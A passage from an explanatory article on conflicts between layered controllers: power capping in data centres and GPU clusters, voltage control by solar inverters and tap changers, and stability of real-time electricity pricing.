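At time 5 the server cap acts again and the cycle repeats, so the server is over budget four-fifths of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a simple version of this pair on one server in their laboratory. Under sustained heavy load, the server went into thermal failover, the emergency response to overheating.

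Their solution is to let only the efficiency controller set the speed. The server cap changes that controller's target instead:

new target = target + gain × (power − budget)

The utilisation target never falls below 75%. In the example, the server cap raises it to 600 ÷ 700, or about 86%, and the efficiency controller then holds the processor at 700 MHz. The power budget takes priority over the usual target. The efficiency controller needs no information about the budget, because it responds to a new target as it would to a change in workload.

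The arrangement still needs controllers that act on well-separated timescales and have moderate gains. The paper proves that the pair is stable if the efficiency controller's gain is below 1 ÷ target and the server cap's gain is below 2 ÷ *c*, where *c* is the steepest rate at which power falls as the target rises. The proof assumes that the workload changes slowly and the processor can run at any speed, and it doesn't cover the other three controllers.

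### Budgets that disagree

In the simulations, each server's budget was 10% below its maximum power, each enclosure's was 15% below and the group's was 20% below. If an enclosure has 20 servers that can each draw up to 100 watts, and every server draws 90 watts, each is within its own budget, but together they draw 1,800 watts, which exceeds the enclosure's budget of 1,700.

The enclosure cap can also allot a server more power than the server's own limit. It divides its budget in proportion to recent use, so a server that drew 6% of the enclosure's power would get 102 watts, 12 more than its limit. If the enclosure cap set processor speeds without accounting for that limit, the server could exceed it.

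In the coordinated design, each upper layer sends down a budget and the server obeys the lower of that and its own:

server's budget = min(own budget, budget from above)

The server in the example stays at 90 watts, and if its share later drops to 80 watts, that becomes its limit. The layers don't need to negotiate under this rule, because a server that meets the lowest of several upper limits meets them all. The rule would not be enough if one layer also guaranteed the server a minimum amount of power, since that minimum could be higher than another layer's maximum.

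### Capped servers that look idle

The placement controller has to estimate how much more work each server could take. Utilisation alone is misleading because a server that is 100% busy at its lowest speed could do more work if it sped up. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore convert measured utilisation to real utilisation, which accounts for the server's speed.

But the conversion doesn't account for why the server is running slowly. Suppose a server has a full speed of 1,000 MHz and its work needs 900 MHz, but a power cap holds it at 533 MHz. It completes 533 MHz of work, so it appears to have 47% of its capacity free. If the placement controller adds another virtual machine, the server falls further behind without appearing any busier. The controller may then add more, which the paper calls a vicious cycle.

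The coordinated placement controller takes the power budgets into account when it plans. It accepts a placement only if

predicted power ≤ (1 − buffer) × budget

at the server, enclosure and group levels. The caps report violations to it, and it adjusts the buffers in response, packing the servers less tightly when the caps are failing.

The paper traces all these conflicts to four causes. The controllers have overlapping objectives, such as average and peak power. They also share actuators, act at different speeds and solve different types of problem. The efficiency controller tracks a target, the caps enforce limits and the placement controller looks for an optimum. Raghavendra and colleagues call shared actuators the "most insidious" cause because they can make a system incorrect as well as inefficient. For example, the server in the table exceeds its power budget even though its cap calculates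 the right speed every time.

### The simulated data centre

The design was tested in a simulated data centre, using records of processor use from 180 servers at nine companies. The simulation compared the coordinated and uncoordinated controllers with a data centre that had no power management. On the low-power "Blade A" servers, coordination cut power by 64%, with a 3% performance loss and 5% budget violations. Without coordination, the paper's text reports a 12% performance loss and 7% budget violations, though its detailed results put the violations at 8%.

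| Version | Power saved | Performance loss | Server budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A, coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
| Blade A, uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Blade A, coordinated, but placement ignores budgets | 76% | 8% | 23% |
| Server B, coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Server B, uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

The uncoordinated controllers saved more power on both types of server. On Server B, a larger machine, they also violated fewer power budgets, but performance fell by 19%. The case for coordination is therefore that it gives a better balance of power and performance, although it did not improve every measure.

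Coordination mattered more when power budgets were tight. With budgets set below the maximum by 20% for servers, 25% for enclosures and 30% for the group, the violation rate was 28% for uncoordinated Blade A servers and 2% for coordinated ones.

Raghavendra and colleagues used simulation because they could not get access to enough machines. They say the differences were smaller than they might have been, partly because most of the recorded servers were only 15–50% busy. Their model also drops any work a server can't finish in time, whereas on a real website unfinished requests would queue up.

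### Queues and delays

Bhattacharya, Culler and colleagues (2012), in *The Need for Speed and Stability in Data Center Power Capping*, tested how a queue of requests affects response time. Their web server, which hosted a copy of Wikipedia, received 120 requests a second and answered each in about 0.2 seconds. When they slowed its processor from 2.6 to 1.6 GHz, it could handle only 85 requests a second. The queue grew by 35 requests a second, and the response time kept climbing.

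Slowing the processor saved 46 watts. Keeping it at full speed and turning away the excess requests kept the response time steady but saved only 26 watts. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend doing both, which requires coordinating the power cap with the software that admits requests.

They also found that layers of feedback can be too slow. One adjustment takes 0.11 to 0.35 seconds to affect a server's power. If the lower layer needs 6 adjustments to settle and the upper layer needs 16, the lower layer has to settle 16 times:

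6 × 16 × 0.11 s = 10.6 s, and 6 × 16 × 0.35 s = 33.6 s

In records from several thousand Microsoft servers, power sometimes rose by 7% of the peak within 10 seconds. Bhattacharya and colleagues advise making one large cut immediately, then using feedback to raise power gradually.

### Dynamo and CapMaestro

Data centre operators often install more servers than their supply could run at full power, because the servers rarely all peak together. This practice, called oversubscription, makes power caps essential. At Facebook, a 2.5-megawatt switchboard could feed four smaller boards rated at 1.25 megawatts each, or 5 megawatts in total.

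*Dynamo* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2016) describes a layered power-capping system that the company had already installed in all its data centres. The lowest controllers read the servers' power every 3 seconds, and the controllers above them run every 9 seconds so that the lower layer can settle first. A controller starts capping when power reaches about 99% of a circuit breaker's limit, and cuts it to 95%. It lifts the cap only when power falls below a third, lower threshold, and the gaps between these levels keep it from repeatedly applying and lifting the cap.

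Dynamo also uses the lower-of-two-budgets rule. In an example from the paper, a board with a 300-kilowatt limit feeds two others, each with a physical limit of 200 kilowatts and a planned quota of 150. They draw 190 and 130 kilowatts, which together exceed the upper board's limit by 20. The upper controller assigns the whole cut to the board that is over its quota, by sending it a temporary limit of 170 kilowatts. That board's controller applies the lower of 170 and 200, and selects which servers to slow. Each server's own power limiter then enforces its cap, so Dynamo, like the 2008 server cap, works by setting another controller's target.

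Wu and colleagues report that Dynamo prevented 18 potential power outages in six months and allowed one data centre to hold 8% more servers. Facebook's load balancer, the program that distributes requests, sent less traffic to capped servers because they responded more slowly. This reduced the load on those servers, whereas the placement controller in the 2008 study would have given them more work. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that caps also helped Google increase oversubscription by 9–25% and Microsoft's Azure cloud raise its safe level of oversubscription from about 6% to 12%.

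Dynamo compares servers' priorities only within the group under each lowest-level controller. *CapMaestro* (Li, Lefurgy and colleagues, 2018) shows why this can slow an important server unnecessarily. In its example, four servers share a budget of 1,240 watts. Each needs 430 watts and can't go below 270 watts. Servers A and B are on one circuit, and C and D are on another. Server A has high priority.

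| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority within each circuit | 350 W | 270 W | 310 W | 310 W |
| Priority across the data centre | 430 W | 270 W | 270 W | 270 W |

The first method gives each circuit 620 watts before applying priorities, so the low-priority servers C and D keep power that A needs. CapMaestro sends a summary of demand at each priority level up the tree, so the top controller can give A's circuit more. When Li and colleagues tested the methods on four real servers, the high-priority server lost 13% of its throughput under the first method and none under CapMaestro. In a simulation with 30% of servers at high priority, a data centre could hold 5,832 servers with CapMaestro, 4,860 with priorities applied only within each circuit, and 3,888 without capping.

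CapMaestro also manages servers with two power supplies on separate feeds. Each supply has its own budget, but the server has only one processor speed to adjust. The controller therefore sets that speed according to whichever supply has less headroom. CapMaestro then gives the other supply's unused budget to servers that need it.

### Power caps in AI clusters

Companies train large AI models on thousands of parallel processors called GPUs. The GPUs have to exchange results regularly, so the slowest one holds back the rest. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta manages power in a cluster of about 83,000 GPUs. They found that letting each GPU or rack manage its own power was ineffective in training.

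Suppose a controller needs to cut 10 kilowatts from a job on 100 GPUs that each draw about 1,000 watts. It could take 100 watts from each GPU, or 500 watts from 20 of them. In the second case, the whole job slows to the pace of those 20 GPUs. The other 80 spend more time waiting and also draw less power, even though they are not capped.

Meta's controller, Dimmer, therefore lowers the limits of many GPUs together. It averages power over seven seconds and lowers the limits when a power device approaches 97% of its own limit. It also gets job sizes from the scheduler, the program that assigns work to GPUs, and protects the largest jobs. A server that stops receiving Dimmer's regular signal returns to a preset limit that is safe for the whole cluster. Ardestani and colleagues credit Dimmer with about 2% more training throughput.

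But Meta's scheduler lacks the 2008 design's link between placement and power budgets. It places jobs according to the network connections between GPUs, without taking into account which power devices feed them. Ardestani and colleagues list a scheduler that uses both kinds of information as a problem for future research.

The cluster also runs a program that deliberately uses extra power to smooth out swings in demand. GPUs draw less power while they exchange results, so when most of a data centre is working on one job, its demand can swing enough to disturb the grid. The program fills the dips with useless calculations that can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. It reduces its load when it competes with real work, and it affects performance by less than 3%.

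Equal power cuts are not always best when a trained model is answering users. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026) divides a fixed power limit unevenly between GPUs that process the user's text and GPUs that generate the reply. The best way to share a cap therefore depends on the workload, and so does the potential gain. *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that training uses nearly all the power set aside for it, which leaves less room for oversubscription.

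*nvPAX* (Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky, 2026) replaces the separate budgeting layers with one program that calculates every device's limit. Unlike the lower-of-two-budgets rule, the program can handle contracts that guarantee a customer a minimum amount of power across several circuits. In a simulation based on records from more than 12,000 GPUs, it met 98.92% of power requests on average and took about 0.26 seconds per calculation. The limits never add up to more than a circuit can carry, but if part of the supply fails, they may be too high until the next calculation, which could be 30 seconds away.

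Raghavendra and colleagues had rejected a central controller as impractical because the products came from different vendors. Even with a central controller, each GPU keeps its own power manager. According to *Minos* (2026), an operator can fix a GPU's speed, but the built-in manager can overrule that setting, typically when the chip exceeds its power limit. The operator and the manager share an actuator, and the manager has primacy. *GridPilot* (2026) has ordinary control loops that run 200 times a second, once a second and once an hour, and a separate safety program that can write power caps directly to the GPUs in a grid emergency. Because the ordinary loops set the same caps, they must not raise them again before the emergency ends.

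A shared cap might also make separate training jobs interfere with each other. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) models jobs whose power rises and falls as they alternate between calculation and communication. When their combined power gets too high, the cap slows them all, which changes the timing of their next peaks. With some controller delays, the peaks gradually come to coincide, especially if the jobs are copies of each other. The paper recommends fast capping loops and a mixture of jobs, but its evidence comes only from theory and simulation. It proposes measuring two real jobs under one cap before anyone relies on this advice.

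## Voltage control: solar inverters and transformer tap changers on one line

A distribution line, which runs from a substation to homes and businesses, often has two kinds of voltage controller. A tap changer at the substation moves the voltage in occasional steps, and the inverters attached to solar panels adjust it within seconds. Unlike data centre controllers that conflict by setting the speed of the same processor, these controllers each have their own actuator, but all the actuators affect the same voltage. The controllers can make the voltage oscillate even when they all have the same target.

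### Why voltage varies along a line

Electricity loses voltage as it flows through a line. In the evening, customers draw power from the substation, so the voltage falls with distance from it. On a sunny day their solar panels may send power back, so the voltage rises with distance instead. US utilities have to keep voltage within 5% of nominal. High voltage can damage equipment, and it can also make generators disconnect, as happened in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

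Devices also exchange reactive power with the grid. This power flows back and forth between the line and the electric and magnetic fields inside equipment, and delivers no energy overall. Injecting it raises the nearby voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. With voltage written as a fraction of nominal, and small losses ignored,

voltage = substation voltage + *R* × active power + *X* × reactive power

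Both powers are the amounts a customer sends into the line. *R* and *X* are the resistance and reactance of the line between the customer and the substation.

Suppose *R* is 0.06, *X* is 0.1 and the substation is at 1.00. A village that draws 0.5 units of active power has a voltage of 0.97. If it exports one unit at midday, the voltage rises to 1.06, which is above the limit. Absorbing 0.3 units of reactive power would lower it to 1.03.

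This works less well on a line with high resistance and low reactance. *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments* (2026) found that inverters on such a line reduced high voltage more effectively by cutting their active power output, which wastes solar energy.

### The tap changer and the volt-var curve

A transformer's output voltage depends on how many turns of wire are in use. A tap changer switches between connection points on the winding, and each step shifts the voltage of the whole line. *A Soft Coordination Method of Heterogeneous Devices in Distribution System Voltage Control* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual control logic. The controller measures the voltage and current at the transformer and estimates the voltage further down the line. If the estimate leaves a permitted range, called the deadband, a timer starts.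 If the voltage returns to the deadband before the timer runs out, the timer resets. Otherwise, the tap changer moves.

The delay is typically 30 to 60 seconds, according to Gonzalez, Johnson and colleagues in *Small Commercial Inverter Laboratory Evaluations of UL 1741 SA Grid-Support Function Response*. This delay keeps the tap changer from reacting to brief disturbances, but passing clouds can change solar output in much less time.

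An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, and it can also inject or absorb reactive power. Its volt-var curve, which a US technical standard called IEEE 1547 specifies, sets the amount according to the local voltage. Without a deadband, the sloping part of the curve is

reactive power = −*a* × (voltage − 1)

where the slope *a* is the controller's gain. The inverter has a limited total capacity, and the squares of its active and reactive power can't add up to more than the square of that capacity. A 5 kVA inverter delivering 4 kW has room for 3 kilovars (kvar) of reactive power, but at 5 kW it has none. The headroom is therefore smallest when the sun is strongest, which is often when the voltage is highest. Owners can avoid this by buying an inverter larger than the panels need.

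### Two safe inverters that oscillate together

Let *u* be the voltage without any help from the inverter. The inverter measures the voltage, and its response determines the voltage at the next step:

next voltage = *u* − *aX* × (voltage − 1)

The voltage settles when two successive values are equal. Subtracting that settled value from both sides shows that the remaining error is multiplied by −*aX* at every step. Because of the minus sign, the voltage overshoots the settled value each time. The swings shrink if *aX* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

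With *X* = 0.1 and *a* = 6, the factor is 0.6, so the inverter is stable. If a neighbour installs an identical inverter at the same point, both respond to the same voltage and their reactive power adds up, so the factor becomes 2 × 6 × 0.1 = 1.2. The table starts with *u* = 1.03 and no reactive power.

| Step | Voltage with one inverter | Voltage with two inverters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.030 | 1.030 |
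| 1 | 1.012 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 1.023 | 1.037 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 1.020 | 1.048 |
| 5 | 1.018 | 0.973 |
| 6 | 1.019 | 1.062 |

By step 6, the two inverters have pushed the voltage past the 1.05 limit, although it would have stayed at 1.03 without them. Real inverters would eventually reach their reactive-power limits, which would stop the swings from growing but not end them. The cause is the same as in the two identical loops Forsman and colleagues simulated, where each loop was stable alone but the gains added up. Here, though, the inverters may belong to different households, and neither owner has any reason to know the other's settings.

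*Multi-Inverter Interaction with Advanced Grid Support Functions* (Li, Smith and Rylander, 2014) simulated two solar plants 0.6 miles apart on a 12.47 kV line. With volt-var control on the 475 kW plant alone, the voltage was steady after a sudden rise. When the 1,235 kW plant used volt-var control too, small oscillations appeared. A gentler volt-var curve or a slower controller reduced them. Averaging the measured voltage over one second instead of 0.05 seconds made the first swings larger, but the oscillation then died out. The paper did not simulate volt-var control on the larger plant alone, so that plant's own gain may have caused some of the oscillation. In the simulation, both inverters also acted at exactly the same moments, which is the worst case.

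### Many inverters on a long line

Two inverters affect each other less when they are at different points on the line than when they are at the same point. In the sensitivity matrix *A*, the entry for inverters *i* and *j* is the change in voltage at *i* per unit of reactive power from *j*. It is approximately the reactance of the path from the substation that both inverters share. If *M* is the diagonal matrix of the inverters' slopes, each step multiplies the voltage errors by −*AM*. The inverters are stable if the spectral radius of *AM*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

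Checking this condition requires data on the whole line. Singhal, Ajjarapu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration*, derive a simpler rule that gives each inverter its own limit, the critical slope:

critical slope of inverter *i* = 1 ÷ (sum of row *i* of *A*)

The system is stable if every slope is below its critical value. Suppose one inverter is at a reactance of 0.1 from the substation and another is twice as far along the same line. The nearer inverter's row is 0.1 and 0.1, so its critical slope is 5. The farther inverter's row is 0.1 and 0.2, so its critical slope is 3.3. This rule is sufficient but not necessary. If both inverters have the same slope, the spectral radius condition shows that the system is stable for any value up to about 3.8.

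Long rural lines are the hardest case because reactance grows with length and the inverters at the far end share most of their path with the others. For *n* evenly spaced inverters with a reactance *x* between neighbours, the last row adds up to *x* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*). With *x* = 0.1, the last inverter's critical slope is 3.3 with two inverters on the line, 1.0 with four and 0.28 with eight. A setting that was safe when the first customer installed panels may become unsafe as more customers install them.

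Weather can also change the slope, because installers often define the curve as a percentage of the reactive power available. When a cloud cuts solar output, the inverter has more capacity left for reactive power, so the same curve becomes steeper. In a small simulated network, Singhal and colleagues found that the steeper curve made the voltage oscillate when the initial slope was 6. A slope of 1 avoided the oscillation but corrected the voltage so weakly that a rise in substation voltage from 1.03 to 1.05 pushed the customer's voltage over the limit.

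A steeper curve leaves a smaller error once the voltage settles, because the final deviation is (*u* − 1) ÷ (1 + *aX*), but too steep a curve makes the voltage unstable. Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, tested how close the slopes could get to this stability limit in simulations of a real Vermont line with 209 homes and 30 solar sites. Their best slopes were stable, but raising them all by 10% made the voltage oscillate until it exceeded the grid's physical limits.

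The remedy is to make each inverter move only part of the way towards the value on its curve:

new reactive power = (1 − *s*) × old reactive power + *s* × value on the curve

The error is now multiplied by 1 − *s* × (1 + *aX*). For the two inverters in the table, with the same slopes and *s* = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.1, so the voltage settles almost immediately. In the Vermont simulations, this incremental rule worked with slopes 25 times steeper than the best ordinary ones and settled in about 9 steps on average, compared with 389. But Russell and colleagues note that IEEE 1547 doesn't strictly specify an incremental approach, so a utility can't assume that its customers' inverters use one.

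### What the inverters minimise

Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* that the voltages settle at values that minimise a single function, although no inverter calculates anything about the line as a whole. They call this approach reverse engineering because they start from the controllers and work out which optimisation problem those controllers solve.

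The one-inverter case shows how it works. At the settled point, *q* = −*a* × (*v* − 1), where *q* is the reactive power and *v* = *u* + *Xq* is the voltage. This can be rearranged to *q*/*a* + *Xq* + (*u* − 1) = 0, which is the condition for minimising

*q*² ÷ 2*a* + (*v* − 1)² ÷ 2*X*

The first term acts as a charge for using reactive power, and the second as a charge for voltage error. For a whole line, the first term is added up over all the inverters, and the second becomes

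½ × [(first voltage − 1)² ÷ *x*₁ + sum of (difference between neighbouring voltages)² ÷ *x*]

where each *x* is the reactance of the section in question. Only the first point on the line has the nominal voltage as its target. Every other point is penalised for differing from its neighbour.

An operator would more naturally minimise the plain sum of squared deviations from the target, which is the objective *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (Zhu and Liu, 2015) starts from. The two objectives can rank the same outcomes differently. The table compares two voltage profiles on a line with two points and equal reactances. Values are in squared percentage points, with common factors omitted.

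| Voltages at the near and far points | Operator's objective | Inverters' voltage term |
|---|---|---|
| 2% high, 2% high | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2² + 0² = 4 |
| 1% high, 1% low | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1² + 2² = 5 |

The operator would prefer the second profile, but the inverters' function ranks the first higher. Zhu and Liu show that this disagreement disappears if reactive power is free and unlimited, because every point can then reach its target. The disagreement matters when the inverters run short of capacity, which is when the operator most needs their help.

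The slope also determines how heavily reactive power is penalised. The penalty is *q*² ÷ 2*a*, so a gentler slope means a larger penalty. An operator who flattens the curves to stop an oscillation therefore also accepts larger voltage errors. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a Southern California Edison line, the voltage came closer to nominal as the slope rose but stopped settling above a slope of 26. The incremental rule removes this trade-off because it reaches the same settled point and its stability depends on *s* as well as the slope. It still minimises the same function, which leaves out things the operator cares about, such as wear on the tap changer.

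### Tap changers that hunt

Some lines have a second tap changer, called a line regulator, partway along. Engineers give the two different delays so that they don't both respond to the same disturbance. If the supply voltage drops, the substation tap changer might act after 30 seconds and the regulator after 40. The first tap usually brings the voltage back into range, which resets the regulator's timer. With equal delays, both would tap when one step was enough.

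Staggering doesn't always prevent hunting. *Parameter Conditions to Prevent Voltage Oscillations Caused by LTC-Inverter Hunting* (Swartz, Celi and colleagues, 2021) defines hunting as devices acting in a repeated sequence that makes the voltage oscillate periodically. Utilities have seen it between tap changers since the 1980s. In the paper's model, two tap changers measure the voltage at different points, but a tap by either one moves both voltages by 0.03. The deadband runs from 0.95 to 1.05.

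Suppose the first point is at 1.04 and the second at 0.94. After 40 seconds, the second tap changer raises the voltages to 1.07 and 0.97. The first point is now too high, so 30 seconds later the first tap changer lowers both voltages back to 1.04 and 0.94, and the cycle repeats.

The two voltages always move together, so the gap between them stays at 0.10. The wider this gap, the less room there is for both to fit in the deadband, and a tap can jump over the remaining room if it is narrower than one step. Hunting is therefore possible if

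voltage gap > deadband width − tap step

In the example, 0.10 is greater than 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. (The paper's formal statement of this condition reverses the inequality, but its proof gives this version.) Different delays would change the timing of the cycle without ending it, because the two tap changers need incompatible values of the same voltage shift.

Inverters can end the oscillation because each one affects the voltage at its own point more than at the other, so it can narrow the gap between them. In the model, the oscillation dies away when the inverters act every 4 seconds with an incremental rule and a moderate gain. If someone reverses the sign of the gain, by mistake or in a cyberattack, the inverters push the voltages away from the target and the oscillation can grow. For this case, Swartz and colleagues calculate that the tap changer's delay must be at least 17 times the inverters'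 delay to rule out hunting, or 51 seconds for a 3-second inverter delay. This ratio applies only to reversed gains, and an inverter with a reversed gain is dangerous even if the tap changers don't hunt.

Inverters and tap changers can also counteract each other without oscillating. In an example from Gonzalez and colleagues, a regulator holds the voltage at 1.04 next to an inverter with a narrow deadband. The inverter constantly absorbs reactive power to pull the voltage down, much like the two controllers with different setpoints in one room. Wang and colleagues point out that if inverters hold the voltage perfectly steady, the tap changer's timer never starts. The inverters then handle all the voltage control and may run out of capacity, and the extra reactive current increases losses in the line.

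Each tap change wears the mechanism, but more solar power does not always mean more tap changes. *Physical Effects of Distributed PV Generation on California's Distribution System* (2015) reports simulations in which substation tap changers moved about 20 times a day, mainly in response to voltage changes on the transmission grid. The yearly count varied by only 1% across all levels of solar power. On one line, solar power had little effect on the regulators until it reached 50% penetration, and it reduced the current through them, which also affects wear. Inverter settings may matter more. Gonzalez and colleagues cite research in which poor volt-var curves more than doubled the number of tap changes and good ones cut it by 20%.

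### A laboratory test that found no conflict

Gonzalez and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories and the safety-testing company UL, looked for conflicts between a 24 kW inverter and utility equipment and found none. They used an extreme curve that called for full reactive power as soon as the voltage left the range from 0.99 to 1.01. The inverter did not respond to a surge lasting three cycles of the alternating current, or a twentieth of a second. It responded to a 30-cycle surge only after the surge had ended, and took about a second to reach full reactive power.

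A tap change takes 30 to 200 milliseconds, and the voltage spike from switching on a capacitor bank, which utilities also use to raise voltage, lasts less than 10. Both are too brief for the inverter to react to. This is good evidence about brief disturbances, but it doesn't rule out hunting, which depends on the voltages after the switching. The test also left out the feedback from reactive power to voltage that makes inverters oscillate, because a grid simulator imposed the voltage. A line with high reactance could behave very differently under such a steep curve.

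The laboratory result and the simulations agree if the inverters settle well before the tap changer's timer runs out. An inverter that responds in a second and has a moderate gain should settle long before a tap at 30 to 60 seconds. But a fast response does not guarantee fast settling. Russell and colleagues count each step as one second, so the 389 steps that their ordinary inverters needed near the stability limit would take more than six minutes, during which a tap changer could act several times. The incremental rule needed only about 9 steps, so it would settle in time. Swartz and colleagues also warn that utilities may shorten tap delays to cope with more variable voltage, which would leave the inverters less time to settle. Even a large difference in speed does not help if the setpoints are incompatible or the deadband is too narrow for the tap step.

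### Schemes with a slow and a fast layer

Many recent designs use tap changers to handle slow voltage changes and inverters to handle fast ones. Poore, Alden and colleagues, in *Voltage and Reactive Power Combined Control of Utility Devices and Smart Inverters*, simulated this approach on a model of a real network with 2,018 nodes. Their program divides the day into periods of similar demand and allows each tap changer or capacitor bank one adjustment per period, while the inverters can adjust every minute. Over 24 hours, the program adjusted the tap changer 7 times and the nine capacitor banks 35 times in total, and all voltages stayed within the permitted range.

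The scheme used 1.66% less energy than conventional control, mostly because it ran the line at a lower voltage. Without the inverters the saving was 1.63%, so they added very little to it. They kept the voltage closer to its target between adjustments but raised peak reactive power from 1.75 to 2.18 megavars. All the inverters followed the voltage at the substation and used the same setting, and Poore and colleagues suggest that local settings might do better.

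*Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Its method, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, sets the tap changer first and uses the inverters for real-time corrections. Singhal and colleagues instead put both layers inside the inverter. A fast loop follows the curve, and a slower one adjusts the curve's slope and offset after the fast loop has settled.

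These schemes depend on the slow layer having time to wait between adjustments. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) simulates a data centre on a distribution line, with at least 30 minutes between tap changes to limit wear. The voltage temporarily leaves its permitted range when the data centre's load changes, so the paper proposes adjusting the GPUs' power use as a fast second layer. The fast layer can also have too little time to respond. *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Voltage Control* (2025) points out that most inverter designs assume the voltage can settle after each disturbance, and proposes using short-term forecasts when supply and demand change too quickly for that.

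Other designs add communication. *OptiQU* (2026) describes current control in medium- and low-voltage networks as mostly local and uncoordinated, and coordinates taps and reactive power across both. *Certificate-based Synthesis of Coordinated Droop Control for Heterogeneous Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) lets inverters exchange information according to fixed rules calculated in advance. The method guarantees a limit on the voltage deviation at each customer, as long as supply and demand stay within assumed bounds.

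Wang and colleagues keep the existing tap changer and train the inverters to influence when it taps. The inverters can prevent a tap by pushing the voltage back into the deadband before the timer runs out, or cause one by reducing their correction until the timer runs out. Exploiting another controller takes the same skill, since the inverters learn to use the tap changer's rule to increase their own reward. That reward reflects only some of the operator's aims. It penalizes voltage violations and line losses but not taps, so the inverters could learn to wear out the tap changer if extra taps reduced losses.

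## Electricity prices and automated consumers

Solar inverters on one line can overshoot because they all respond to a voltage that they all change. Electricity prices can link consumers in the same way. The upper layer, a market operator or retailer, publishes a price, and thousands of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries each minimise their own bill. Their combined response changes demand, which changes the next price.

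### A price that follows demand

Suppose a market operator sets a new price every five minutes from the latest demand. At 10,000 MW the price is €50 per megawatt-hour, and each extra megawatt adds €0.02. Consumers use 10,000 MW at €50 and cut their demand by *k* megawatts for each euro above that:

demand = 10,000 − *k* × (price − 50)

next price = 50 + 0.02 × (demand − 10,000)

Substituting the first line into the second shows that each period multiplies the price's deviation from €50 by −0.02*k*. If consumers respond by 40 MW per euro, the factor is −0.8 and the deviation shrinks toward zero. At 60 MW per euro, the factor is −1.2 and the deviation grows. The table starts just after a brief 500 MW jump in demand.

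| Period | Price at 40 MW per euro (€) | Price at 60 MW per euro (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| 1 | 42.00 | 38.00 |
| 2 | 56.40 | 64.40 |
| 3 | 44.88 | 32.72 |
| 4 | 54.10 | 70.74 |
| 5 | 46.72 | 25.12 |
| 6 | 52.62 | 79.86 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the inverters, except that the price slope replaces the line's reactance and the consumers' response replaces the volt-var slope. Every consumer reacts sensibly to the published price, but that price reflects demand before anyone reacted.

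### Relative price elasticity

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) extends this analysis to nonlinear supply and demand curves. In its basic model, the operator knows the generators' costs but not the consumers' preferences. The operator forecasts that demand will be the same as in the previous period, and sets the price at the cost of generating the last unit needed to meet that forecast. Each extra unit costs more to generate and is worth less to consumers. Consumers adjust immediately to the current price. The model leaves out congested lines, limits on generators and uncertain generation.

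The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same measure for generators. In the example, a 1% rise from €50 is €0.50. At 40 MW per euro, consumers would use 20 MW less, or 0.2% of demand, and generators would supply another 25 MW, or 0.25%. The ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity, called the relative price elasticity, is therefore 0.8, which is also the size of the factor in the first column. In the second column, the ratio is 1.2.

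Under the theorem, the market settles from any starting price if θ\*, the largest size of this ratio at any price, is below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the stable column, the ratio would reach 1.25 at a price of €100, because demand is lower there and supply is higher. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore allow other measures of responsiveness, and a market is stable if θ\* is below 1 under any one of them. The simplest compares the slopes of demand and supply, which here are 40 MW per euro for consumers and 50 for generators, so the ratio is 0.8 at every price.

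Random changes in demand keep even a stable market moving. The paper measures volatility as the average change in the logarithm of supply from one period to the next, and proves that

volatility ≤ *C* ÷ (1 − θ\*)

where *C* depends only on the size of the disturbances. The limit is 2*C* when θ\* is 0.5, 5*C* at 0.8 and 20*C* at 0.95. A market could therefore become erratic well before it became unstable, although an upper limit doesn't prove that it would.

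Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated a day of five-minute prices with an average demand of about 4 GW, and compared the volatility with that of a market where demand ignored the price. Volatility was 51 times as high when almost all demand responded, and 2.3 times as high in a case that kept 70% of the unresponsive demand. Those two runs used different cost curves, but volatility also rose as the unresponsive share shrank in a set of runs with a single cost curve. A few households on real-time prices would therefore do little harm. Limiting how quickly consumers can change their demand would also help, because it makes demand less responsive.

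### Consumers who can wait

A car charger can often postpone its work, so its response may depend on past prices as well as the current one. Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, model a consumer who knows how much electricity each period requires but can put off using it. Generation costs α times the square of output, and postponed demand costs the consumer β times the square of the backlog. If the consumer expects the next price to equal the current one, the approximate best response is

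consumption = planned demand − (price − previous price) ÷ 2β

The market is stable if and only if α/β is below 1/2. In the paper's simulations, prices settled at a ratio of 0.48 and diverged at 0.51.

Memory of past prices therefore doesn't guarantee stability. Memory of past consumption can help if the consumer also has a reason to stick to the plan. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty of ρ times the square of any departure from planned demand. The market is then stable if

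α/γ < 1/2 + ρ/γ

where γ replaces β and includes expected future costs. With α = 2.04 and γ = 4, their price equation gives swings that eventually grow by about 1.3% a period without the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 makes them shrink by 2% a period, and a penalty of 1 by 25%. But too high a penalty slows the return to balance, because consumers then hardly move from their last level of consumption. The fastest recovery comes at a penalty of about 2.

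### Batteries and the Belgian balancing price

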